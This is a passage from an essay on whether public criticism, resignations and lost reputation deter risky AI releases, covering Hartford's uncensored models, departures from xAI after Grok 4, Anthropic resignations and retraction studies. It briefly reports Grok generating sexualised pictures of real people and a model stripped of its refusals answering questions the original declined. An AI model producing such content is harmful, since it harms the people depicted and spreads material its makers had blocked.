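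The discussion then became hostile. One of Hartford's supporters accused the complainant of emailing him threats, and others insulted the complainant. A Hugging Face employee closed the thread because of the personal attacks and said the company would keep investigating the original report. Hartford later wrote, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, that his human opponents had tended towards "shrill demagoguery". Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* mentions minor harassment from 4chan against people who tried to block the use of such models.

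According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz soon gave Hartford a grant for his next project, Dolphin. He said the firm paid for the computing and had no control over the project, though it could decide whether he should thank it in the release. The firm also planned a dinner where grant recipients could make professional contacts. In May 2026, Hartford described himself on his website as an AI scientist, after 25 years as a software engineer.

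His case shows that a general loss of respect may matter little to someone with a few well-placed admirers. He needed only one funder, so critics would have had to persuade every possible funder to refuse him.

### Departures from xAI

Researchers can also punish a company by leaving it, declining its job offers or refusing to collaborate with it. xAI is a good test of whether they do. Rivals condemned the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, and Grok's sexualised pictures of real people caused a much larger scandal around the start of 2026.

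*Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced in one week of February 2026 that they were leaving xAI. With the departures of the co-founders, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu and Jimmy Ba, half of the founding team had gone. Fortune's *X-odus* (2026) suggested that the losses might complicate plans to sell shares in SpaceX, which was acquiring xAI.

The public explanations for the departures had little to do with safety. Some of the engineers planned to start something new, and Musk said that a reorganisation had required "parting ways with some people". Curry (2026) notes in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* that Wu and Ba spoke positively of their time at xAI and that Ba thanked Musk. Kyle Kosic, one of the other four founders to leave, had returned to OpenAI in June 2024, more than a year before xAI released Grok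 4.

Anonymous former employees were more critical. One, who had left earlier in the year and feared retaliation, told Field for *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that many people at the company were disillusioned by its focus on sexual content and disregard for safety. Ha cites a former employee's claim that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

Both sets of explanations are hard to weigh. People who leave a company run by a powerful billionaire have good reason to be polite, especially if they want investors for their own start-ups. But an anonymous source's impression that many colleagues were unhappy doesn't establish why any of them left. At most, the evidence suggests that xAI's approach to safety contributed to some departures. No researcher appears to have said publicly that they turned down a job at xAI, or refused to work with its staff, because of Grok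 4.

Of the people named in these cases, the engineer Devin Kim has the clearest claim to have lost a job, and he had objected to how xAI was developing Grok. In June 2026, he sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him the previous September for raising concerns about Grok's safety. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors and lost his job shortly before he was due to present safety issues to xAI's leaders. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) adds that he had warned Grok could spread discrimination or information about weapons.

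These are allegations in a lawsuit, and xAI may have had other reasons for dismissing Kim. If they are true, he lost his job for objecting, and nobody is known to have lost a job for releasing Grok 4.

### Resignations over other matters

Several well-known resignations from AI companies were not protests against a release. In the same week as the xAI departures, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) treated his departure and those from xAI and OpenAI as a sign of ethical concern, but acknowledged that the exact reasons varied.

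Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (PBS, 2026). His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested.

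Giving up those shares made Coxon's concern more credible, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he was objecting to the race to build more powerful models, which would continue even if Anthropic kept its next model private. His resignation is evidence that some researchers will give up money over safety concerns, but not that they will do so over a particular release.

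### Careers after a retraction

Other sciences offer more evidence about lost reputation. When a journal retracts a paper, it publicly marks the work as unreliable or improper, and researchers can measure what happens to the authors afterwards.

*Costly Collaborations* (2014) compared biomedical researchers who had co-authored a retracted paper with others who had not, from five years before the retraction to five years after. Co-authors suffered more when the retraction was for fraud than when it was for error. But the average numbers of authors, institutions and countries on their papers did not noticeably change, so other scientists apparently kept working with them.

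A later study, Sharma and Mukherjee's *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023), examined 5,972 retracted papers with 24,209 authors and similarly found that stigma rarely affected the authors' collaboration networks. People who stop publishing have no new co-authors to count, so studies of this kind may miss the scientists whose careers suffered most.

Some younger scholars leave research after a retraction, according to studies summarised in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a paper about ethics statements at a data visualisation conference. It also says the consequences depend on whether the cause was a mistake or misconduct. When one of its authors published a correction, colleagues took it as a sign of good faith, though the paper warns against generalising from this.

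The reason for a retraction affects how far readers should trust the author's other work. A contaminated sample may ruin one experiment without casting doubt on the next, but someone who invented data once may have done it before, so colleagues have reason to doubt everything that person has published.

Scientists who make honest mistakes can suffer because people associate retractions with fraud. *An index to quantify scientific debt* (2026) cites a 2012 study of biomedicine and the life sciences in which misconduct accounted for 67.4% of retractions and honest error for 21.3%. Someone who knows only that a journal retracted a paper would therefore be right to think misconduct about three times as likely as error, which gives an author who made a mistake a strong reason to explain it publicly.

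Junior researchers have less other work for colleagues to judge them by. One retraction removes a third of the record of a doctoral student with three papers, but only half of one percent of the record of a professor with 200, who probably also has a permanent post. Being famous protects an author less after fraud, because colleagues have more papers to doubt. Even Nobel laureates have had to accept retractions after evidence that someone had manipulated the data.

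### Why AI careers may be different

Retraction studies measure careers by publications, which works poorly in AI because companies hire many of the best researchers and keep much of their work private. An AI researcher who stopped publishing after a scandal could seem to have a damaged career while earning far more in industry. Biomedical scientists can move to industry too, but many of those in the studies probably depended more on grants and journals than AI researchers do.

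A retraction for fraud makes people doubt a researcher's skill, whereas critics of a dangerous release often complain that the system works too well. GPT-4chan imitated its forum convincingly, and Hartford's model answered questions that the original refused. An employer who disliked either project could still conclude that its maker was a capable engineer.

The comparison fits better when the work was bad or the author needs journals to accept it. Both were true of Hashemi and Hall's paper on recognising criminals from their faces, which the journal retracted over missing ethics approval. A university researcher in that position has more reason to fear colleagues' disapproval than an independent developer does.

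### Individuals and companies

Critics of public shaming object that it falls on individuals more than on firms. As named individuals, Kilcher and van Strien faced hundreds of critics, while a company can divide responsibility among many employees and keep selling its products. Retractions have a similar effect. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that the responsible authors lost citations but their institutions did not.

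Companies can also put pressure on employees who criticise their products. In December 2023, a Microsoft engineer named Jones posted a letter on LinkedIn about the safety of OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft used in its own tool. According to his later letter to Microsoft's board, described in Fortune (2024), a manager told him that the company's legal team demanded that he delete the post, and he reluctantly did.

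Kilcher decided by himself to run the bots and publish the model, so it was reasonable to blame him by name. Outsiders often can't tell who made the decision at a company, and in those cases they criticised the company itself, including Meta for Galactica and xAI for Grok 4. Companies also respond to such criticism. Interconnects argued in 2023 that most companies began testing their models for harmful output entirely for reputational reasons.

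The lack of known job losses also weakens the objection but does not remove it. Van Strien received death threats over a dataset he withdrew within about a day, and a less established researcher might not have had their employer's support. Critics could reduce the unfairness by directing their complaints at whoever had the authority to stop a release, which at a large company usually means executives rather than the engineers listed on the paper.
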